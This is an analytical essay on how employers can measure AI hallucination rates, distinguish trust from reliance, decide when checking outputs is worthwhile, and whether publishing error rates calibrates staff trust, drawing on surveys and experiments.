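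The comparison group doesn't help measure errors either. After adjusting for job, age, interest in AI and other differences, the department estimated that Copilot raised people's satisfaction with the quality of their own work by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, but these ratings don't reflect errors that people didn't notice.

### How often employees say they check

For errors that an employee finds only by checking, d is the chance that she checks multiplied by the chance that the check finds the error. If she checks 60% of outputs and finds half of the errors in them, she notices 30% of all such errors. Surveys about checking measure only the first factor, and most measure it poorly.

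The largest of these surveys comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed people through online panels between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The sample included 32,352 workers in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, according to *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025). The university team designed the study and analysed the data, though Lockey's post and part of Gillespie's funding come from a research partnership with KPMG Australia.

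Lockey and Gillespie call the 66% "staggering", but it is the share of people who have ever skipped a check. By the same formula used for noticing, if every employee skipped the check on just 2% of outputs, about 64% would have skipped at least one after 50 outputs. The same result could also occur if two-thirds of employees never checked anything and one-third always did. Answers to this question can't be used to distinguish between those two workplaces, which would need very different remedies.

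Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 56% of employees had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Like the Copilot diary, this figure misses mistakes that employees didn't notice. It also covers any kind of mistake, including ones caused by a bad prompt.

Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* coincidentally also reports 66%, but as the share of AI outputs that workers used as produced or with only minor revisions. This is closer to what an employer needs because it describes ordinary use rather than a person's worst behavior. However, it measures editing, and a careful check that finds no errors leaves no edit. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality. An unedited output may have been correct, or its errors may have gone unnoticed.

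It is better to ask people how often they check AI output than whether they have ever failed to check it. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed over 1,000 employed US adults for a 2026 report. Of these, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it, according to Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026). Even so, "review" could mean reading the text once or opening every source, and "occasionally" could mean one output in three or one in thirty.

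Broader questions produce higher figures. In a Connext Global (2026) survey, 60% of respondents said they had been personally involved in a case where AI harmed an outcome, which included causing frustration or complaints. A customer might complain about a chatbot even if its answers contained nothing false. Newspaper and magazine headlines omit most of these distinctions. The headline of *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026) includes the claim that "barely any workers" verify AI output. A manager would need to know what that survey counted as verifying before using it to judge her own staff.

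All of these surveys rely on self-reports. Employees may forget checks they skipped, or count a quick glance as a review. They also have reasons to look careful. Lockey and Gillespie report that 61% of employees had avoided revealing that they used AI, and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. People who hide their use from colleagues may be more open in an anonymous survey than with their employer, so a company's own survey will probably overstate how much its employees check.

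### Making error reports usable

An easy improvement is to ask about each output instead of the whole trial. The Business and Trade diary already had questions about every use, including whether the employee had checked the output and what she had changed. Its question about false information came later and covered everything since October. If the department had asked it about each use, it could have reported how many of the 1,424 uses produced a hallucination that the employee noticed, with separate figures for meeting summaries, emails and other tasks. The rate would still have left out errors that employees missed, but nobody would have had to guess how many outputs each person was remembering.

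An employer can collect similar data all year by giving staff a button to report errors and dividing the number of confirmed errors by the number of logged outputs. If the log shows 10,000 outputs in a month and staff report 60 that an expert confirms are wrong, the reported rate is 0.6%. Without the log, the employer would have only a count, like the tally of court filings, and couldn't calculate a rate.

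The reported rate is still lower than the hallucination rate, because an employee has to notice the error and then decide to report it. If r is the chance that she reports an error she has noticed, then

reported rate = p × d × r

The value of r may be small because reporting takes time, and employees who have hidden their use of AI can't report its mistakes without revealing that they used it. An anonymous form would remove the second obstacle.

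**Planted errors** can test expert checkers, and they also show what share of hallucinations staff notice and report. The employer adds one error to each of 100 sound outputs and sends them to employees in the normal way. If staff report 30 of the 100, d × r is about 30%, so the hallucination rate is 0.6% ÷ 0.3, or 2%. Of the 10,000 outputs, about 200 contained a hallucination, and staff failed to report about 140 of them. With only 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share reported is 22% to 40%, which puts the hallucination rate between about 1.5% and 2.7%.

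The calculation works only if planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones. Staff would easily catch a price changed from £400 to £4,000, so planting errors like that would make them look more alert than they are and the tool look more accurate than it is. It is better to copy real hallucinations from earlier outputs into similar documents. The employer should also keep planted errors rare, because people who find a false statement in every fourth summary will probably start reading more carefully than usual.

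An error planted in live work could reach a client or inform a decision, so somebody has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove each one before the document is used. Staff should know in advance that the tests take place, and that managers will use the results to assess the tool and the checking process, not individuals. Some staff will then check more carefully, which is good for the work but means that the measured figure applies only while the tests continue.

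**An audit of a random sample** measures the hallucination rate without depending on what employees notice. An expert checks outputs drawn at random from the log for hallucinations, including outputs that nobody complained about. If she finds hallucinations in 20 of 400 outputs, the rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%.

She should also compare each faulty output with the document the employee finally used. Suppose employees had corrected 2 of the 20. The other 18, or 4.5% of the sampled outputs, led to finished work that still contained a hallucination. For a manager deciding whether current checks are good enough, that figure is more useful than the rate for the tool alone. But the audit gives only a rough idea of how well employees notice errors, because 2 out of 20 is compatible with a true correction rate anywhere from 3% to 30%. The employer can measure this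 more precisely by planting errors, since it chooses how many to plant.

Auditors miss errors too, and a second auditor who works separately can help estimate how many. Suppose the first finds 15 faulty outputs and the second finds 12, with 9 on both lists. The second auditor caught 9 of the first one's 15, or 60%. If she catches 60% of all faulty outputs, and she found 12, there are about 20 in total. Together they found 18, so both missed about two. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for anyone to see, such as a plausible figure whose source neither auditor opened.

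## What trust and reliance mean, and when relying is warranted

The number of errors that reach finished work depends on what employees do with an output, and only partly on what they believe about the tool. Some people trust a tool but never use it, and others use it every day despite distrusting it. To know whether staff rely on a tool too much or too little, an employer has to measure belief and behaviour separately.

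### Trust, reliance and willingness to rely

The usual definition of trust comes from research on automation. In 2004, the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See defined it as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve her goals in an uncertain situation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is observable behaviour such as accepting or rejecting advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction but describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party.

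That second description mixes a belief with a decision. Someone may think a tool is right 95% of the time and still refuse to risk her job on it. Three terms make workplace measurement clearer. Trust is an employee's belief about how likely the tool is to be right. Reliance is acting on its output, with or without checking. Willingness to rely is readiness to use the tool for a task, which depends on trust as well as costs, rules and colleagues' attitudes.

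Trust is calibrated when it matches the tool's reliability on the task at hand. Suppose a tool gets 94% of meeting summaries and 80% of data analyses right. An employee uses it equally often for each and expects it to be right 87% of the time on both. Her trust is correct on average, but she trusts the summaries too little and the analyses too much.

Surveys of trust rarely measure calibration. In *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, Batchelder (2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI. A third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees. The survey did not compare trust with how often the AI was right, so either group could be better calibrated.

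People's reports of how much they rely on AI only moderately predict their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings explained about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### When trust and use come apart

An analyst might believe that an AI tool summarises contracts well but still write her summaries herself because her manager thinks less of people who use AI. She has high trust in the tool but little willingness to rely on it.

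Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman found evidence for this kind of worry in a 2026 paper in *The Leadership Quarterly*. According to a Hebrew article, *Study: Using artificial intelligence at work harms managers' trust in employees* (Blizovsky, 2026), they ran six studies. Five were economic games in which participants decided whether to trust another person, and the decision affected how much real money they earned. In the sixth, academic supervisors assessed real work by graduate students. The first two studies had 392 and 601 participants.

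In a single experiment, supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time if the employee had worked without AI and 24% of the time if the employee had used it. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* that the supervisors knew about the AI use but did not judge the quality of the work. A manager who has worked with someone for years has more evidence to judge by, so the gap may be smaller in a real office. The experiments measured trust in the employee, not in the tool. The claim that employees respond by avoiding AI is an inference.

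Accounts of the paper disagree about whether company policy helps. Blizovsky writes that the penalty persisted when the employer merely allowed AI, but shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the employer explicitly encouraged its use. Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, also makes an exception for explicit encouragement, but Tangermann writes that the penalty applies even then. Blizovsky's account is probably right, because the article includes Bigman's own chart of the policy results. A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a small penalty.

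Disclosing AI use seems to have a similar drawback. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments in which more than 5,000 participants tended to place less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI. An employee who expects this reaction may avoid the tool or use it in secret, so low reported use doesn't show that staff distrust the tool.

In the opposite case, a policy officer thinks the tool often gets dates wrong but has one hour to write a briefing. She uses it because she could not finish the briefing without it. Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly.

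Software developers often use AI without trusting it. In the newsletter *The Optimistic Iconoclast*, alklaser cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey of 49,000 developers, of whom 84% used or planned to use AI at work and 29% trusted its output. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 55% used or planned to use AI without trusting it. The year before, the figures were 76% and 40%, so use or planned use rose while trust fell. Using AI without trusting it can be sensible for developers, because they can run code they doubt. The policy officer is in a worse position because she has the same doubts but no time to check the output.

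### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

Over-reliance means accepting outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or redoing outputs that are right. Over-reliance can come from automation bias, which PsyPost describes as blind trust in automated output over human judgment, and under-reliance can come from algorithm aversion, which it describes as distrust of computer programs altogether.

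Suppose an employee receives 1,000 outputs, 4% of which are wrong:

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 900 | 24 | 924 |
| Rejects or redoes | 60 | 16 | 76 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs = 24 ÷ 40 = 60%

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs = 60 ÷ 960 = 6.25%

An over-reliance rate of 60% is realistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect AI advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them.

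The employee made the right decision on 916 outputs, or 91.6%. A colleague who accepted everything unread would score 96%, even though his over-reliance rate is 100%. When a tool is usually right, a single score for good decisions favors people who don't check its outputs. Raees and Papangelis do not count such compliance as appropriate reliance, which requires a person to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

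The colleague's approach may still be better for the employer. If redoing an output takes 30 minutes, the employee spent 38 hours redoing the 76 she rejected to catch 16 errors. Her effort was worthwhile only if each of those errors would otherwise have wasted more than about 2 hours 20 minutes.

In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that isolate the effect of advice, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again.

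relative AI reliance = cases where she switches to the right answer ÷ cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where she keeps the right answer ÷ cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose she answers 200 questions. She is wrong at first on 60 that the AI gets right, and corrects 45 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. She is right at first on 10 that the AI gets wrong, and keeps her answer on 4, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. Neither measure counts the other 130 questions, on which her first answer and the AI's are both right or both wrong.

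These measures are easier to use in experiments than in offices, because an employee who asks an AI for a draft seldom writes her own first. They also need many questions when the AI is accurate. Here, a single changed answer among the 10 would move relative self-reliance by ten percentage points. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure of this kind. Novices were the participants in 20 of the 22, so the results may not apply to experts at work.

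An intervention can improve one measure and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed the features behind the advice (confidence interval 0.3 to 32.9%), but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation (confidence interval 1.0 to 24.6%). These intervals are too wide to establish the size of either effect. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice, have the opposite trade-off, reducing over-reliance but increasing under-reliance.

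The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* raised the share of good decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice, but they did not help participants tell correct from incorrect advice. An employer who saw only the overall gain might wrongly conclude that staff had become better at catching errors.

*The confidence equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people rated companies' credit over three sessions with help from an AI. Their first estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions and became more accurate, though they still tended to anchor on their first impressions. They may have learned to rate companies better without learning to recognise the AI's mistakes.

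### What users believe about an answer

To decide which outputs to accept, an employee has to judge individual answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, compared readers' judgments with the models' own. For multiple-choice questions, the method was:

1. Record the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. The probability of its preferred answer is the model's confidence.
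2. Ask the model to explain that answer.
3. Show a participant the question and the explanation, but not the model's confidence, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct.

In an illustration from the paper, the model gives its answer a 46% probability of being right, a reader gives it 95%, and the answer is wrong. The researchers call the difference between the reader's confidence and the model's the calibration gap. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than the reader's does. An employee who is 90% sure of every answer from a tool that is right 90% of the time is well calibrated on average, but cannot tell which answers to check.

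In the first experiment, the 122 participants tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. The second experiment, with 179 participants, used explanations of three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the certainty expressed in the explanation matched the model's confidence.

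The size of the overestimate probably does not carry over to current tools. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all long superseded. The researchers also chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% right. People used to a more accurate tool would overestimate the models' accuracy on such a set, even if their trust was reasonable for everyday questions. Most participants also lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves.

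The effect of length is more likely to last, because the researchers varied length deliberately and the effect depends more on readers than on models. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. An employer can ask for short answers that begin by stating the model's confidence, if someone has tested whether that stated confidence tracks the model's accuracy.

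### A rule for when to check

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that checking catches the error, L the loss if an error gets through, and c the cost of checking. All costs are in minutes. An employee who relies on the output without checking expects to lose p × L. If she checks, she spends c and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L from errors she misses. Checking is better when

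c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

Suppose an output has a 4% chance of containing an error (p = 0.04), a check catches 80% of errors (d = 0.8), and checking takes 5 minutes. If an uncaught error would waste 120 minutes, checking saves 0.04 × 0.8 × 120 = 3.84 minutes on average, less than the 5 minutes it takes. If the error would waste 600 minutes, checking saves 19.2 minutes on average and is worthwhile. Checking breaks even when an error would waste 5 ÷ (0.04 × 0.8), or about 156 minutes.

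The same quantities help to decide whether to use the tool at all. The table assumes that the tool saves 20 minutes per output over manual work, and that manual work contains no errors. The second assumption biases the comparison against the tool, and a real comparison would account for the losses from human mistakes.

| Loss from an error | Net saving without a check | Net saving with a check | Best choice |
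|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 15.2 minutes | 14.0 minutes | Rely without checking |
| 600 minutes | −4.0 minutes | 10.2 minutes | Check |
| 6,000 minutes | −220.0 minutes | −33.0 minutes | Do the work by hand, or find a better check |

A loss of 120 minutes is plausible for a poor internal document. Scott's *The Workslop Crisis* cites research by BetterUp and Stanford on "workslop", AI content that looks professional but does not move a project forward. A colleague needs around two hours to rework each piece. The sender doesn't lose that time, so if she counts only her own, L is close to zero and she will never check. The employer therefore has to set the rule using everybody's time.

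The result depends heavily on d, the share of errors a check catches. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* points out that people who lack the background to judge an output may not know what a good one looks like or notice that something has gone wrong. If such an employee catches only 20% of errors, checking an output in which an error would lose 600 minutes saves 4.8 minutes on average but takes 5. She shouldn't spend time on the check, but she shouldn't rely on the output either, because the expected loss of 24 minutes exceeds the 20 minutes the tool saves. Somebody who knows the subject should check it, or she should do the work another way.

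Checks also cause false alarms. If checking leads the employee to redo 5% of correct outputs, at 30 minutes each, the rework adds an average of 1.44 minutes per output and raises the break-even loss from 156 to about 201 minutes.

A narrow check can be worthwhile even when a full check is not. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of the citations in the legal drafts that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson generated. If looking up a case takes one minute and always exposes an invented one, the lookup is worthwhile whenever an invented citation would do more harm than losing about 15 minutes of work, and few lawyers would rate the harm that low.

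### Harms that time cannot price

Some losses cannot be measured in time. A wrong dose can injure a patient, and a false statement in a report on welfare penalties can affect people who had no say in choosing the tool. Five minutes saved on each of 10,000 outputs is 833 hours, which could offset the patient's injury under a rule that counts only time.

For serious errors, an employer can instead limit the share of outputs that still contain an error after checking, which is p × (1 − d). In the example, that share is 0.8%, or 8 in every 1,000 outputs. If that is too many, a second checker who also catches 80% of the remaining errors would reduce the number to 1.6 in every 1,000. The true figure would probably be higher, because two people tend to miss the same plausible mistakes.

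A ceiling prevents many small savings for employees from outweighing a grave harm to an outsider. It still involves a trade-off, because staff time is limited. An employer who insists on two checks for every dosage note has less time to check everything else, and should compare the two uses of staff time openly. It makes sense to use a ceiling where an error could cause harm that is hard to undo, and the time rule for the rest.

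### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Karen Feigh calls the time and mental effort of checking AI output the "verification burden". In her essay for The Conversation, available from the Kansas Press Association as *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), she argues that this burden often offsets the gains from AI. Checking is a different task from writing, and it is no easier. A review of 86 studies found that people remember what they produce far better than what they only read, so a checker may know the material less well than an author would. Text that is easy to read also seems more credible.

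An employee who finds an error then has to correct the work and recheck it again, and people are less likely to fix a mistake the more work it takes. A check that finds nothing can feel like wasted time. Feigh adds that the employee remains responsible for work partly handed over to a system, a problem the engineer David Woods described in 1985.

Her most direct evidence about time is a randomised trial by the research group METR, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which newer models have surpassed. The 19% covers everything the developers did, including writing prompts and waiting for replies, so the trial is better evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them than that checking AI output cancels those savings.

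Some evidence points the other way, including in Feigh's own essay. She cites economists who found productivity gains in office work, and she says the studies do not establish a universal verification "tax". Wilkins's headline for her argument, that errors are "erasing any productivity gains", overstates it. In a 2026 Gallup survey, 77% of employees who used AI for coding said it had a positive effect on their productivity, as did 68% of those who used it for writing and editing and 65% who used it for search or research. These figures are self-reported, and the developers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect on their own productivity.

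The Department for Business and Trade timed people in small observed sessions instead of relying on self-reports. Copilot users were much faster at summarising reports but slower at analysing data.

A language model saves no time when checking its output properly takes about as long as doing the work. Fully checking a meeting summary against the recording can take as long as the meeting did, while looking up a citation or running a formula on known numbers takes a minute or two. An employer should therefore time the checks as well as the drafting before deciding which tasks to use a tool for.

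When a tool becomes more accurate, the number of errors its users miss falls by less than the number it makes, because people become less vigilant when automation usually performs well. Feigh cites a two-decade-old study that found this pattern among people who worked with automated decision-making systems. Suppose a new model lowers p from 4% to 1%, but employees now catch only half of the errors instead of 80%. The tool makes a quarter as many errors, but the share of outputs with an uncaught error falls only from 0.8% to 0.5%.

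Employers can also reduce the time spent on checking in ways that make it nearly useless. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that if expert reviewers resign, junior colleagues may replace them, trust AI content more readily and sign it off quickly. A junior who approves each output in one minute and catches a tenth of the errors would save four minutes per output compared with the reviewer in the earlier example, but 36 of every 1,000 outputs would go out with an error instead of 8.

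## Whether knowing the rate calibrates employees' trust

An employer that has measured its tool's hallucination rate can tell staff what it is, in the hope that they will trust the tool as far as it deserves and check its work accordingly. That hope depends on five premises:

1. The rate applies to the tasks employees give the tool.
2. Employees understand the rate.
3. The rate changes their belief about how reliable the tool is.
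4. The new belief changes what they check.
5. The extra checking falls on the outputs that are wrong.

The first three premises are enough to calibrate trust, but fewer errors will reach finished work only if the last two also hold. Experiments show that a stated rate can change what people believe, but they give much less reason to expect that knowing an average rate will help employees find the faulty outputs.

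### Whether the rate applies, and what employees take it to mean

A separate rate for each kind of task is more likely to apply to an employee's work than one overall figure. But her results also depend on the prompts she writes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a randomised study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants. Members of the public who used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ identified the relevant medical conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The same models scored 94.9% when the researchers tested them alone.

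Some of those people may have ignored good advice, so the gap is not a difference in hallucination rates. But it shows that testing the model alone can be a poor way to predict the results people get. An employer can largely address this objection by measuring the rate on a random sample of prompts its own staff wrote, and again after each update.

Telling employees the rate doesn't ensure that they understand it. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users in March 2025 and showed them chatbot answers with confidence labels such as "85%". Some took the percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Employees could similarly think a 4% hallucination rate for summaries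 means that 4% of every summary is false, when it means that one summary in 25 contains something false.

People may also find any figure reassuring, however bad it is. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to detect deception with help from a model. Those who read that the model was 50% accurate, no better than chance, trusted it more than those who saw no figure. When the researchers explained the 50% as a frequency, nearly all of this effect disappeared. In a later experiment on detecting deception, reported in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust, so the effect may not be reliable.

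Still, writing the rate as a frequency takes no extra effort. "About 4 of every 100 meeting summaries contain at least one false or unsupported statement" is harder to misread than "96% accurate" because it also specifies what the employer counted and out of what total.

### Whether a stated rate changes belief

The most direct test comes from Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. It predates today's chatbots and used a model that predicted the outcome of speed dates. Each participant went through these steps:

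1. She read about two people who had been on a speed date, and predicted whether one of them would want to see the other again.
2. She saw the model's prediction and could change her answer.
3. After 20 dates, she saw how accurate she and the model had been. She then did 20 more.

The researchers gave groups of participants different figures for the model's accuracy on earlier data, and repeated the figure beside every prediction. Everyone in the first experiment saw the same predictions, so only the stated figure could explain a difference between groups.

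| Experiment | Participants | Stated accuracy | Accuracy they then observed | Did the stated figure still matter afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but less |
| 2 | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | After 100%, but not detectably after 55% |
| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at all three levels |

In the first experiment, the stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often participants switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it. After they had seen the model's actual accuracy, the stated figure explained 1.4%. Its effect on the trust they reported shrank similarly. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

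Participants also reacted only to large differences in stated accuracy. Those told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than those told 60% or 70% or given no figure. Yin and colleagues found hardly any significant differences within either group, even though a model that is 95% accurate makes half as many errors as one that is 90% accurate. If employees respond similarly, telling them that the hallucination rate has fallen from 4% to 2% may not change what they do.

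A stated rate therefore sets a first impression, which experience then weakens. This is a bigger problem at work than in the experiment, where participants saw their exact score. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time and an employee notices only one error in ten, it will seem 99.5% accurate to her. She will gradually come to believe that figure instead of the correct one. The employer can counter this by regularly publishing new audit results, which would give employees accurate feedback, as the experiment's feedback screen did for participants.

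Experience can also push trust too low. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done. One group began by seeing 15 of a statistical model's forecasts next to the true results, another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

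The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's in forecasts about students, and 90 to 97% more when ranking US states by number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. In the first study, average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.04 among people who had skipped the first stage and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

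Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Those who did were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not significant in one of the four studies that compared the two groups.

Yin and colleagues' exploratory analysis of how individuals changed their minds was more encouraging. Participants tended to trust the model more after learning that it had been more accurate than they were, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy. The tasks differed from Dietvorst's, but one possible explanation for the contrast is that Dietvorst's participants saw every error as it happened, whereas Yin's saw only two totals. If so, a published rate may reduce trust less than the individual errors employees see, especially if the employer publishes the human error rate for the same task beside it. An employer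 that understates the tool's error rate is likely to lose trust when staff find out.

In their main experiment, in June 2025, Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked for Meta at the time, showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and most versions carried a confidence label, sources or both. The researchers set the label independently of whether the answer was right.

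Participants rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. After they learned whether the answer was right, which label they had seen had no detectable effect on their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence label, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The labels described single answers, not a measured rate, and no participant used the chatbot. But the results fit the older pattern, in which people adjust their beliefs slightly in response to a figure until they have better evidence.

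### Whether a change in belief changes checking

An employee can accept that a tool makes mistakes and still rely on it as much as before. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements it had generated.

General warnings have a poor record. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested that standard notice in a randomised trial with medical students. Blanchard and colleagues report that it did not significantly change how far the students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

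A more specific disclaimer did better in one test. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people hard reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong half the time, and answered again. One group saw a reminder under each piece of advice to verify it and adapt it to the problem. A second group saw highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high. A third got advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it. The table covers cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

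| Advice shown with | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implied answers helped people resist bad advice, but people in these groups also seemed to follow less of the good advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between resisting bad advice and following good advice. That result is fragile because its p-value was 0.04 in a study with many comparisons. It is also fragile because no method improved the balance on a second task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. The groups' final scores on the law school questions did not differ significantly.

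Bo and colleagues also doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working, since people learn to ignore repeated warnings. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the same concern about standard notices that appear under every kind of answer.

People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

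Another approach is to make people think before they use an output. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 34 employees of a large company. Each employee answered eight questions from colleagues about matters such as leave and travel, using company documents and a suggested reply. The suggested replies came from Flan-T5-XXL, a model long since superseded, and half contained hallucinations. On some tasks, employees had to write an answer before seeing the suggested reply, had to read the document first, or saw relevant passages highlighted.

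Hallucinated suggestions lowered the average quality of finished answers from 5.77 to 4.34, on a score built from six yes-or-no questions. None of the three methods significantly reduced the damage, but the employees were already fairly good at spotting errors. They used the suggested text in 92% of tasks when it was sound and 13% when it was hallucinated. They had the source in front of them and instructions to check against it. Their tool was also wrong half the time, which gave them more reason to stay alert than an employee whose tool is wrong 4% of the time.

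Twelve of the 34 people used hallucinated text at least once, and some did so while knowing the right answer. One added the correct rule, to use a personal card for a private hotel stay, without deleting the tool's statement that an employee could use the corporate credit card.

These results are stronger evidence against general warnings than against rates. Most employees already know that a chatbot can make mistakes, so they learn nothing new from the notice. A rate can change what they do, because someone who knows how often a tool fails at data analysis can decide whether checking is worth five minutes. In Yin's experiments, participants followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was high. But they had nothing to check its predictions against, so the experiments don't show whether a low stated accuracy makes people check more.

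### Why an average cannot show which output is wrong

Suppose an employee receives 1,000 outputs, of which 40 contain a hallucination. Once she learns that the rate is 4% and believes it, her trust in the tool is calibrated, but every output looks 4% likely to be wrong. If she picks outputs to check at random and catches 80% of the errors in them, she will need about 31 checks on average to catch one error.

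She would do better with information about which outputs are more likely to be wrong. In the invented example below, she has time to check 200 of 1,000 outputs. The 1,000 are made up of 800 meeting summaries, of which 2% are wrong, and 200 data analyses, of which 12% are wrong. A third option is a cue attached to individual outputs, such as an expression of doubt. In the example, the cue flags 200 outputs, including 30 of the 40 that are wrong.

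| What she checks | Errors among the 200 | Errors she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 200 outputs at random | 8 | 6.4 |
| All 200 data analyses | 24 | 19.2 |
| The 200 flagged outputs | 30 | 24.0 |

Task-specific rates triple the number of errors she catches in the same time, but they cannot help her choose among the data analyses. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores had the same limitation. The scores calibrated people's trust but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

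An average error rate is enough when the sensible policy is to check all outputs of a given kind or none of them. Under the checking rule, a 4% error rate may justify checking every summary that goes to a client and none that stay in a private notebook. The fifth premise matters only when an employee has to choose which outputs to check.

Blanchard and colleagues consider targeted information more promising than general warnings. A 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues found that descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. An employer that has audited its AI system's outputs already has the material to write a similar note for employees, such as "most errors in our meeting summaries are action items assigned to the wrong person".

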